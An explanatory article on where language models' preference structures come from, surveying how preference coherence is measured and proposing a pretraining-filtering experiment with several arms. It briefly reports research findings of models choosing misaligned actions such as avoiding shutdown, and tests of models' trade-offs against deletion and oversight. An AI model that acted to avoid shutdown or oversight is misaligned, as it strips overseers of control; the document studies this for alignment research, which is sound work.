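# Filtering pretraining data to find out where a language model's preferences come from

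## What a model's preference structure is and where it might come from

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. When offered a choice between two outcomes, it will usually pick one, and its picks across many thousands of pairs form a pattern called its preference structure. In more capable models, this pattern is close to what a single ranking of all the outcomes would produce, though nobody trained the models for that. One proposal for finding the cause is to remove from a model's training text the passages in which people or machines choose, want or value things, train a new model on the rest, and check whether the ranking is still there.

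### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model reads a corpus, a body of text drawn largely from the web, and at every point assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually followed more probable. The procedure treats a restaurant review, a will and a villain's monologue alike, as text to predict. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text.

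Midtraining briefly continues pretraining on selected material. Tice and colleagues used another 50 billion tokens of longer documents, better text, and a small number of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the format of later tests. These two stages produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many then apply preference optimisation, commonly a variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training item holds two answers to one request, with the better one labelled, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Reinforcement learning may follow, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring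 rule rewards the good ones. The "preferences" in preference optimisation are about answers to requests, and they belong to whoever labelled the answers, often another language model. They are different from the trained model's preferences about outcomes in the world, which they may help to cause.

### What it means for a model to prefer something

Most work on the subject follows a procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Experimenters show the model two short descriptions, labelled A and B, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and require a single-letter answer. The descriptions come from a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The experimenters ask about the same pair repeatedly, swap the order of the two options, and record how often the model picks each.

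"Prefer" here means only that a model behaves as if its choices came from a preference ordering, which is how Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use the word in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. It doesn't imply that the model wants or feels anything. One might still object that picking a letter in a hypothetical has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) partly addressed that objection by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. These choices also showed stable patterns.

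A model's preference structure includes both preference content, which is what options the model favours, and preference coherence, which is how closely its choices fit a single ranking. Suppose a city can build a hospital, a museum or a stadium. One model ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse. Their preferences differ in content but are equally coherent, because each model's choices all follow from one ranking. A third model that picks the hospital over the museum, the museum over the stadium, and the stadium over the hospital is less coherent, because no ranking fits all three choices.

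The content of a model's preferences is easy to reverse. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned copies of the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on survey answers in eleven different mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority opinion. On questions where the two majorities differ, the copies ranged from never siding with the Democrats to doing so 99% of the time. The experiment measured whose answers the models gave, not whether each model's opinions were consistent with one another. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, treat a shift in what a model prefers as a legitimate effect of training, but a loss of consistency as damage. A filtering experiment needs to make the same distinction. If a model that never read restaurant reviews likes different restaurants, the content of its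 preferences has changed, but checking whether its ranking is still consistent takes a separate measurement.

Models' preferences become more coherent as their general capability rises. Mazeika and colleagues found this pattern in stated choices, and Wang and colleagues found it in performed ones. Yet no training objective requires coherence. Next-token prediction rewards matching the text, including text by authors who contradict each other, and DPO compares answers to one request at a time. Neither penalises a model for preferring hospitals to museums, museums to stadiums, and stadiums to hospitals.

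### Five candidate sources

Human text about choosing and valuing is the most obvious possible source of a model's preferences. The web is full of reviews, advice columns and political arguments, and a model that predicts them well has to reproduce what people tend to favour. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found signs of this before any post-training. The base model behind Tulu 3 8B, an open assistant, completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10. So what a model prefers can come from pretraining. It is harder to explain how imitation would make those preferences coherent because, as Chawla and colleagues point out, the text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that even when each person's ranking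 is consistent, majority votes can still produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A model that faithfully copied the majority's preferences should show the same cycles. For imitation to produce coherent preferences, the model must also settle on one typical voice, or on an average that happens to be consistent.

A narrower version of the idea is that a model's preferences come partly from text about AI systems. Novels, news stories and safety research describe machines with goals, often a single goal pursued relentlessly. Developers tell a finished assistant that it is an AI, and it may then act like the AI characters in its training text. Tice and colleagues have the best evidence that such text matters. In one set of test scenarios, their base model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, 45% of the time, compared with 31%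 for a model trained on a corpus with most discussion of AI removed. This result, too, is about what a model prefers rather than how those preferences are structured. A character with one overriding goal might well rank outcomes consistently, but the scenario tests were not designed to measure that.

Alternatively, coherence may have little to do with values. To rank the parrot consistently below some larger good, a model needs a stable concept of each outcome and has to read the question correctly every time, whichever option comes first. These are ordinary competences that improve with scale. Chawla and colleagues ran two of their four tests on purely factual comparisons, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes, and there too they found more inconsistency than noise around a single ranking could explain. Text about wanting things is an unlikely source of inconsistent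 isotope rankings. But the results are too uneven for competence to explain them fully. Chawla and colleagues estimated that OLMo 3 7B's answers reflected nearly five separate orderings for the familiar city populations and only one for the much harder half-lives.

Post-training could also produce a model's preference structure. Reinforcement learning typically gives each answer a single score, and a model that learns to rate answers on one scale might come to rate outcomes that way too, though this is conjecture. There is solid evidence that post-training changes the content of a model's preferences, but researchers disagree about which stage is responsible. Parikh tracked three open models through training and found that their brand recommendations shifted by 11 to 24 percentage points at DPO but mostly stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning. In the experiments of *Value Drifts*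 (2025), supervised fine-tuning set a model's values and the usual preference datasets barely changed them, because the better and worse answers in those datasets express similar values. The results may differ because brand recommendations and values respond to different aspects of training.

Post-training may affect how coherent a model's preferences are. Nutter and colleagues report decisiveness, the average strength of a model's fitted preference over all pairs, which runs from 0 (always indifferent) to 1 (always firm). They tested two versions of OLMo-3-32B, Instruct and Think, which share all training up to the end of midtraining and differ only in post-training. Instruct's decisiveness is 0.61 and Think's is 0.33. Think's chat format may have lowered its score, since the same researchers suspected that the format distorted its answers on a different test, of factual belief. Further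 fine-tuning can also lower coherence. In the informal research note *your model organisms might be fried*, a team at Arcadia Alignment found that most models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave in some specific way had lost much of their decisiveness.

Finally, measured preferences depend partly on the design of the test. Parikh notes that base models favour whichever brand is listed first, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for large position biases in several finished assistants. A model that always answers "A" will look indifferent once the experimenters average over both orders. Training it on the question format can raise its measured decisiveness without changing what it favours. The choice of options also matters. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, reports that GPT-5.1's choices among 144 teaching scenarios were 99.78% transitive, meaning almost free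 of cycles. But he wrote the scenarios in sets of three, one embodying a principle of good teaching, one neutral and one violating it. Options that differ so clearly are easy to rank consistently, and closer ones would probably give a lower figure.

These sources can combine, and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) gives a possible example. The paper identifies directions in the internal activity of OLMo-2-32B that correspond to good and bad states, and compares checkpoints saved after each stage of training. The directions hardly changed after pretraining, but their influence on the model's choices grew markedly at the DPO stage. Pretraining may create the representation of good and bad states, and post-training may then connect it to the model's choices.

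### Why existing models cannot settle it

It is hard to tell from existing models which features make preferences coherent, because those features tend to change together. A newer model has usually been trained on a different corpus, with more computing power and a different post-training recipe, and companies seldom publish any of the three in full. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports that GPT-4o made consistent trade-offs in all six categories tested, while its successor GPT-5 did so in only three. The paper attributes this to different training priorities, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot rule out differences in the corpus as the cause.

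Convergence between models also has several possible causes. Mazeika and colleagues observed that models' rankings become more alike as the models get larger, and they hypothesised that overlapping pretraining data causes this. Larger models could also agree more because they understand the options better, or because developers use similar post-training methods. Parikh found that 102 models converged on the same brand recommendations, and suspects that the cause is the judge models that label answers during preference optimisation.

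Even when two assistants share a base model, it is hard to tell why their preferences differ. Nutter and colleagues measured a decisiveness of 0.65 for the released Qwen3-14B assistant. They also built their own assistant from the same base weights, using some extra web text and a modest 200,000 post-training examples, and it reached 0.18. The released assistant was also more capable, averaging about 81 on capability tests, while theirs averaged 38 on much the same tests. The gap in decisiveness could therefore come from the difference in post-training or the difference in capability. Comparing the saved stages of one open model holds the corpus fixed, so it cannot show what the corpus contributed.

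In counterfactual pretraining, researchers train a new model from scratch on a corpus they have deliberately changed and hold everything else fixed, to learn what the change causes. Each training condition is called an arm. One arm would train on the full corpus, and another on the corpus without preference-laden text, which is text that states, describes or enacts choosing, wanting or valuing. A third would omit text about AI systems and their goals. Because a model may get worse simply from reading less, a random-deletion control would omit as much text as the filtered arm, chosen without regard to content. All the arms would then go through identical post-training, and testing them on the same questions before and after would show what that stage adds. Competence is the one candidate explanation the design cannot directly hold fixed. A model that has read nothing about choosing may give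 answers that look incoherent only because it doesn't understand questions about choices.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of October 2026. The closest completed experiment is by Tice and colleagues, who pretrained models from scratch on a corpus filtered to remove text about AI. They left human preference text in place and measured which actions the models chose.

The closest figures on coherence come from Nutter and colleagues, who studied models trained on added documents about values during midtraining and then given ordinary post-training. A Qwen3-14B model given documents about an AI that cares for animal welfare had a decisiveness of 0.16, against 0.18 for a control trained on generic text instead. A 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model given documents built around a written constitution for AI behaviour scored 0.57, against 0.62 for its control. Decisiveness was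 slightly lower with the added documents in both cases, whereas one might have expected it to be higher if text about values makes preferences coherent. This is weak evidence against the imitation accounts at best, because the differences are small and a model already trained on the whole web may gain little from more documents about values, even if it would lose a lot by never having seen any.

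## How the coherence of preferences is measured

Decisiveness figures like those Nutter and colleagues report are hard to interpret without knowing how they are calculated. Most come from the procedure Mazeika and colleagues introduced, or from a close variant. The procedure is sensible and fairly easy to run, but language models do much worse on other tests of coherence that several groups have since built.

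### From single letters to a fitted ranking

The 500 outcomes include gifts to the model (a kayak, a horse, $500,000), jobs it might take (fry cook at McDonald's, chief technology officer of Google), public events and disasters. Few share a unit, so a model can't rank them all just by comparing numbers.

The experimenters ask about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. They sample at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities for each answer unchanged. If the model picks the kayak in 15 of the 20 answers, the pair gets a preference probability of 0.75.

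Comparing all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes would take about 2.5 million answers per model, so Mazeika and colleagues query only some pairs. They start with a random set in which every outcome appears equally often and fit a provisional ranking. Then they repeatedly query pairs that are close together in the ranking and have had few comparisons, and refit the ranking each time. This produces a more accurate ranking from the same number of questions, but each model gets a different set of pairs, weighted towards outcomes it ranks close together. A filtering experiment should instead use the same fixed list of pairs in every arm.

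To get from pairs to a ranking, Mazeika and colleagues fit a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome, meaning how much the chooser values it, as a quantity that wobbles from one question to the next. On each occasion the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the wobbles are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability of preferring outcome x to outcome y is

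$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded answers, and the means give the ranking.

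The search always finds some ranking, even for a model that answers at random, so Mazeika and colleagues test the fitted utilities on held-out pairs. For each pair, they check whether the model chose the outcome with the higher mean utility more than half the time. The share of pairs where it did is the held-out accuracy. This measure ignores how strong a preference is, so a 51% preference counts the same as a 99% one.

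### A worked example

Suppose the hospital, the museum and the stadium have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 1. The difference between any two utilities then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The hospital beats the museum with probability Φ(1/1.41) = 0.76, and the museum beats the stadium with the same probability. The hospital beats the stadium with probability Φ(2/1.41) = 0.92.

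Decisiveness is the average distance of the probabilities from an even split, scaled so that 0.5 counts as 0 and certainty counts as 1. The three pairs score 0.52, 0.52 and 0.84, so this chooser's decisiveness is about 0.63.

If the experimenters ask about each pair once, a triple can form a cycle in either of two directions, each about 5% of the time. A chooser with one perfectly consistent ranking therefore produces cycles in about 10% of triples, purely because its answers are noisy. If the experimenters instead took the majority of 20 answers for each pair, the cycles would almost disappear. A cycle rate therefore means little unless the paper also reports how many answers were collected for each pair.

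Some other simple choosers are useful for comparison:

| Chooser | Decisiveness | Cycle rate, one answer per pair | Does one ranking predict its majority choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of 1, 0 and −1, variance 1 | 0.63 | 10% | Yes |
| Means of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, variance 1 | 0.08 | 25% | Yes, given enough answers |
| Flips a coin for every question | 0 | 25% | It has no majority choices |
| Always picks the first option | 0 after balancing the order | 25% if the order is random | It has no majority choices |
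| Flips a coin once per pair, then sticks to the result | 1 in the raw answers, near 0 after fitting a long list | 25% | No |

The second chooser has the same ranking as the first, but its preferences are weaker, so its choices look random in a small sample. The last chooser's preferences are as strong as possible, but they don't form a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign of completeness, meaning that the model has a preference about every pair. They note that confident choices could still be arranged at random, so they also report cycles and held-out accuracy.

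### What the original measurements found

The main text of *Utility Engineering* gives the number of models tested as 23, but its appendix lists 33. They range from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights to a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion, and include proprietary systems such as GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues plotted each measure against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. More capable models gave more confident answers and were more consistent when the order of the options was swapped, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. The cycle rate fell sharply as capability increased, to below 1% for the largest models. Since noise alone produces cycles, a rate this low in sampled answers requires choices that are firm as well as consistent.

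All the listed models are finished chat assistants, so these results can't show whether a base model already has a coherent ranking before post-training.

In one of their more demanding tests, Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes. The two should match if the model weighs outcomes by their probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as the chance that a party would win a future election. In that version, the correlation between the size of the gap and MMLU accuracy was about −0.68. This test requires a stronger form of coherence than ranking outcomes consistently, but it also requires more knowledge and arithmetic.

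Mazeika and colleagues' treatment of position bias is more debatable. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. They conclude that a model always answers "A" to express indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie, and averaging over the two orders did improve the held-out accuracy of the fitted utilities. This explanation fits GPT-4o, whose choices change sensibly with the sum, but a weak base model might also answer "A" every time because it hasn't understood the question.

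Superficial changes to the prompt had little effect on the rankings. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors, rewordings of the question, and long software logs placed before it. This is reassuring, but the checks cover only two closely related assistants, and in every version the model still had to choose between two described outcomes.

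### Ladders of graded outcomes

If a model prefers cleaning up a river to building a stadium, it should still prefer the clean-up when it is more thorough. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test from this idea in *Incoherent Values?* because they argued that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They took outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder of seven rungs. They kept only the 100 ladders whose order a second model, GPT-5.5, could reliably reconstruct.

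Each rung was then compared with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, with 20 answers per comparison. This gives a curve of seven win rates for every ladder and statement, which should never fall as the rungs get higher. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of curves met this condition, and the best result was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When choosing between two rungs of the same ladder, however, the models picked the higher one 97.3% of the time. They could tell which version was better, but sometimes chose it less often than a worse version when each was compared with the same outside statement.

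The failures are milder than the pass rate suggests, because one small dip anywhere makes the whole curve fail. On average, a curve that moves in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates. Flat curves also pass, so a model that always picks the outside statement would pass on every curve. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves. With reasoning on, it had the highest pass rate and the smallest share of curves with a statistically detectable trend, at 58%.

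The most relevant result for a filtering experiment comes from Ajayi and colleagues, who tested GLM-4.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, before and after post-training. The base model passed on 10.1% of curves, and the post-trained model, with reasoning off, passed on 79.5%. This looks like strong evidence that post-training creates coherence.

Ajayi and colleagues scored the two versions differently. For the base model, they used the probability of each answer, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. For the finished model, they counted answers sampled at temperature 0, where repeated answers are nearly identical, so the curve stays flat where the probability dips slightly. By the more forgiving measure, the two versions were almost equal, with one-directional curves accounting for about 96% of the variation in both. The base model did respond to the rungs. If its seven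 probabilities had fallen in random order, only about one curve in 5,000 would have passed, and knowing the rung helped to predict its unseen choices on 99 of the 100 ladders. Post-training may well have made the choices more orderly, but we can't tell how much from the gap between 10% and 80%.

Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with size. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family with reasoning off, the pass rate was 25.3% for the smallest model, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. Turning reasoning on raised all three rates, and the smallest model's rose to 58.2%. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so size is a poor proxy for what a model has learned. The result gives reason to doubt that coherence is a simple function of size, though three models from one family are too few to overturn a trend across dozens.

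Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning off, they averaged 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion, but 68% for outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, and a filtering experiment could test it by analyzing contested and uncontested subjects separately. Another possibility is that ladders about religion are harder to order.

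### More than one ranking

If a model's choices reflect a single ranking with some noise, they should satisfy a condition that decision theorists call strong stochastic transitivity. If the model picks the hospital over the museum 76% of the time and the museum over the stadium 76% of the time, it should pick the hospital over the stadium at least 76% of the time. In the worked example the figure was 92%, so the condition holds.

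Chawla and colleagues checked this condition in seven open-weight models. They used the two factual tests, a test of which joke is funnier, and a test of whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Each test had 50 items, and they asked about every pair in both orders, under four wordings, with random labels. They then measured the average shortfall from the condition and compared it with what noise around a single ranking would produce. The shortfall was larger than noise would explain in nearly every combination of model and test. When they repeated the analysis within a single wording and order, this was true of every combination, so position bias and rewording can't be the whole explanation.

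Thurstone's model must satisfy the condition only when every outcome has the same variance. Chawla and colleagues assume that it always must, but Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome. Suppose a hospital has a mean utility of 1 and a variance of 1, while a museum and a stadium have means of 0.5 and 0 and variances of 0.01. The museum beats the stadium almost every time, but the hospital beats the stadium only 84% of the time because its utility varies far more. This breaks the condition even though there is a single ranking. Some of the violations may therefore be compatible with the model that Mazeika and colleagues fit.

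No choice of variances can produce a cycle in the majority choices when the noise is independent. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B showed such a cycle: it usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each consistent in itself, and answers from one of them at random. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases the mixtures predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the biggest gains on the moral dilemmas and the isotopes. Describing the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B took only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Describing human answers to the moral dilemmas, pooled across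 many people, took between two and three.

On factual questions, the extra rankings look more like confusion than a clash of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could resemble a mixture of rankings. Still, the possibility of a real mixture matters for any measure of coherence, because a model that answers half the time from one firm ranking and half from its exact reverse would have a decisiveness of 0, the same as a model that answers at random.

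### Economic axioms and AI-specific trade-offs

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models against six of the requirements economists set for a consistent chooser. The models chose between investment portfolios that had just two attributes, an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster measured the exact strength of a preference in a single pass by reading the model's internal scores for the letters "A" and "B", instead of sampling repeatedly.

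Models did very well on three of the requirements. They ranked portfolios without cycles, favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, and changed their choices smoothly as the numbers changed. They did worst at giving identical portfolios labelled A and B equal probability, and at keeping the odds between two portfolios unchanged when a third, worse than both, was added. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences depends on how the options are presented.

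If that holds beyond portfolios, decisiveness is a more fragile measure than the cycle rate, because it depends entirely on preference strength. But portfolios are an easy test of transitivity, because a model that applies any fixed formula to two numbers will never produce a cycle. Near-perfect scores on portfolios are therefore weak evidence of how the model would rank a horse against a carbon tax.

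The sixth requirement concerns how much of the model's probability falls on the permitted letters. Few studies of assistants need to worry about this, but a base model may put most of its probability on other words, and a preference computed from the small remainder could be an artifact of formatting.

*Beyond Mimicry* examined the trade-offs eight models made about their own treatment. The models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five categories, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power, closer oversight or deletion. A sixth category offered free time as a reward for picking 2. The penalties came in 11 levels of severity, and each model answered 50 times at every level. The study counted a model as coherent in a category if its choices shifted substantially with severity, either gradually or in a single switch. This happened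 in five of the 48 combinations of model and category, while 26 showed no trade-off.

Those numbers are weaker evidence against coherent preferences than they appear. The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise points, so a model that picks 3 whatever the penalty is consistently ranking points first. Claude Opus 4.1 behaved identically at every penalty level in four of the six categories, and the study classed all four as showing no trade-off. By contrast, GPT-4o's answers tracked severity in all six categories but met the stricter standard in only one, mostly because its curves fluctuated as severity increased. The study is better evidence of how sensitive models are to these penalties than of whether their preferences conflict.

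### How much the question format contributes

These studies used different models, outcomes and question formats, so it is hard to tell which difference accounts for their disagreement. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tried to isolate the effect of format by presenting eight models with 15 outcomes about AI systems, including shutdown, memory loss and human oversight, in five formats. The formats were a forced choice in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues, two games played for points like the one in *Beyond Mimicry* (one with numerical severity levels and one with verbal ones), a direct request for an exchange rate between outcomes, and a request to predict a coming choice.

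Hung then split the variation in the scores into parts. Of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% changed with the format and 12.4% held across formats. The same calculation on simulated data with no format effect gave an average of 27.8% because the estimates are noisy, so noise alone would produce a much lower figure than 87.6%. Averaged over the models, the forced-choice ranking had a correlation of 0.01 with the ranking from the numerical game and −0.29 with the one from the verbal game. Forced choices and predictions of forced choices correlated at 0.99, but they ask practically the same question. This fits the robustness checks on GPT-4o, which changed the wording but kept the format.

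The exact percentage may not be reliable, because Hung worked alone during a research sprint and three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too many unusable answers to stay in the main analysis. He also wrote some of the verbal game's wording himself, and acknowledges that an error in its direction could explain the negative correlation. Questions about a model's own shutdown may also be unusually sensitive to format, since developers train assistants to answer them in particular ways. Human oversight was an exception, with differences between models staying largely consistent across formats.

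Hung measured preference content rather than coherence. A model could rank options with perfect consistency within each format but rank them differently from one format to the next. In a filtering experiment, using the same format for all arms removes any distortion that affects them equally, but the arms could still differ in one format and not in another. Hung's projections suggest that a second format would improve reliability more than extra repetition. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, increasing the repeats from five to ten would raise his result from 0.35 to 0.38, while increasing the formats from five to ten would raise it to 0.52.

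### Whether measured preferences predict behaviour

A ranking fitted to forced choices matters more if it also predicts a model's answers to open questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that option more than 60% of the time, which is far better than guessing among many paintings. Llama-3.1-8B gave it 36.6% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on forced choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of its open answers that matched its top-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

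Saying which painting to save only states a preference. The task choices that Wang and colleagues studied are closer to behaviour, and they were orderly too. However, Hung cites 2025 work by Tagliabue and Dung that compared what models reported about themselves with what they chose in a behavioural task, and found that the two could disagree. It is reasonable to conclude that stated preferences carry some information about behaviour, more in capable models than in weak ones. If a filtering experiment shows a change in stated preferences, researchers should check it against at least one task where the model's choices have consequences within the test. They can only do this after post-training.

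### What a filtering experiment should report

Each arm should answer the same pairs and triples, and the same method should score the base models and the finished assistants, to avoid the problem with GLM-4.5. Reading the probabilities of the two letters directly would suit this well. The arms will be open to inspection, and exact probabilities can distinguish a faint ranking from a coin flip without thousands of repeated questions. The method works only for answers given without reasoning, so an arm that reasons first would need repeated sampling as well. The experimenters should then publish at least the following:

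- The share of probability that falls on the permitted letters, and how often the choice changes when the options swap places.
- Decisiveness, calculated both from the raw answers and from the fitted utilities.
- The cycle rate among majority choices, with close calls counted separately from firm ones.
- The held-out accuracy of a single ranking, and how much a mixture of rankings improves on it.
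- The pass rate on ladders of graded outcomes, with flat curves listed separately.
- The correlation between the fitted utilities of different arms, which measures preference content.
- The main results again in a second question format from a different family.

Factual comparisons such as city populations belong in the same battery, as a check on whether an arm can handle paired questions at all.

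A fall in decisiveness from 0.6 in the unfiltered arm to 0.3 in the filtered one could have several explanations. If the filtered model also answers "A" far more often whatever the order, it may be handling the format poorly. If the order has little effect and the majority choices still fit one ranking, the model has the same kind of preferences in a weaker form. If a mixture of rankings predicts the choices much better than a single ranking, the model may be switching between several consistent rankings. The clearest sign that filtering has damaged coherence would be more cycles among firm choices, ones the model repeats in both orders, with no similar rise on the factual questions. Decisiveness might not fall much in that case, at least in the raw answers, so an experiment that reported only decisiveness could miss this damage.

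## Which models to compare and what each explanation predicts

A coherence score describes a single model, so what researchers can learn from a filtering experiment depends on which models they compare.

### The quantity to estimate

Call the full corpus D and the targeted text T. The experiment estimates how much coherence a model gains from having T in its corpus:

$$\Delta_T = \mathbb{E}_s\left[C(D, P, s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_s\left[C(D_{-T}, P, s)\right]$$

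C(D, P, s) is the coherence score of a model pretrained on D and then post-trained with recipe P. The seed s fixes the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. E averages over several seeds because two runs on the same text won't score exactly the same. D with the subscript −T is the filtered corpus. The architecture, number of training tokens, document order and post-training recipe are the same on both sides.

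Filtering shortens the corpus, so to keep the number of tokens equal, the experimenters can cut the other arms to match or fill the gaps with fresh web text that has passed the same filter. Filling is better if there is enough text, because the surviving documents then appear at the same point in training in every arm. But the experiment then compares T with whatever replaced it. If encyclopedia articles replace restaurant reviews, the filtered model has trained on fewer reviews and more encyclopedia articles, and either change could affect its score.

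The estimate also includes any coherence the model gains just from understanding the questions better, which only capability tests can separate out.

Held-out accuracy would be a poor choice for C. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that single rankings fitted to the choices of seven recent models in four subject areas predicted between 88.9% and 100% of held-out choices, with a mean of 94.4%. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6%, about the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. With scores this close to the maximum, two arms could have similar accuracy even if their preferences differed considerably in firmness. Decisiveness has more room to vary. Nutter and colleagues measured 0.65, 0.68 and 0.85 in three released assistants. Decisiveness can't be the only measure, for the reasons given earlier, but it is a convenient example.

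### The arms

A full version of the experiment would have seven arms:

- The full corpus, as the reference.
- No human preference text, such as reviews and advice.
- No AI-goal text, such as novels about machines with goals.
- Neither kind of text.
- Random deletion.
- No text about an unrelated concept that comes up about as often, such as the weather.
- Inconsistent choices. The human preference text stays in, but a language model rewrites it so that the choices no longer fit together.

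If there is enough fresh text to replace what was deleted, the random-deletion arm trains on another sample of the same corpus and should differ from the full arm only by chance. This control matters more when text is scarce and the filtered arms have to train on less text or repeat some of it. Each control must also delete as much text as the filtered arm it is compared with. Human preference text takes up far more of the web than AI-goal text, so the two filtered arms need separate controls.

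Random deletion removes a little text on every subject, whereas a filter removes nearly all the text on one. Losing nearly all the text on any subject might make a model worse, and the arm that removes weather text measures that effect. Weather would be a reasonable match for text about AI goals. Probably no single neutral subject is common enough to match text about human preferences, so the experimenters would have to remove several together.

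The arm with inconsistent choices is the most informative in principle and the hardest to build. It tests whether a model needs to read about *consistent* choices or just about choices. Different authors already contradict one another, so the rewriting has to make each author's own choices inconsistent. One reviewer might prefer the quiet hotel to the cheap one, the cheap one to the central one, and the central one to the quiet one. Few real documents contain three linked choices, so most of the rewriting would have to make a choice contradict the author's own reasons, as when a diner praises every course and vows never to return. A model trained on many such documents may learn that reasons don't predict choices, which would damage its comprehension as well as its preferences.

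The rewritten text would also reflect the style, and possibly the preferences, of the language model that rewrote it. The experiment therefore needs an eighth arm, in which the same language model rewords the same passages without changing the choices in them.

### What each explanation predicts

For each of the five candidate sources, the table below shows how the finished assistants should compare with the full-corpus arm if that source were the only source of preferences. General competence is the exception, because it could explain coherence but not why a model favours one option over another.

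| Arm | Human preference text | Text about AI goals | General competence | Post-training | Test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human preference text | Content shifts, coherence falls | No change | Content may shift, coherence falls only if competence does | No change | No change |
| No AI-goal text | No change | Content shifts, coherence falls | Content may shift, coherence falls only if competence does | No change | No change |
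| Neither kind of text | Content shifts, coherence falls | Content shifts, coherence falls | Content may shift, coherence falls only if competence does | No change | No change |
| Random deletion | No change | No change | Slight fall in coherence if less text means less competence | No change | No change |
| No weather text | No change | No change | Slight fall, mostly for outcomes involving weather | No change | No change |
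| Inconsistent choices | Content blurs, coherence falls | No change | Coherence holds if the model still understands the questions | No change | No change |

An explanation can be right about what a model prefers but wrong about why those preferences are coherent. Perhaps the most likely result is that removing human preference text changes which options the model favours but leaves its ranking about as consistent as before. That would fit what is already known, since training text easily changes the content of a model's preferences, while coherence rises with capability. In that case, imitation would explain the content of the preferences and competence would explain their coherence.

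The columns for post-training and test format are identical, so experimenters can't distinguish those two explanations by changing the pretraining corpus. They have to vary the post-training to test the first and ask the questions in another way to test the second.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented. They show how to read the arms together, and they are not a forecast.

| Arm | Decisiveness (invented) |
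|---|---|
| Full corpus | 0.60 |
| Random deletion, matched to the human preference text | 0.57 |
| No text on several neutral subjects, same amount | 0.55 |
| No human preference text | 0.41 |
| No AI-goal text | 0.58 |
| Neither kind of text | 0.30 |
| Human preference text reworded, choices kept | 0.56 |
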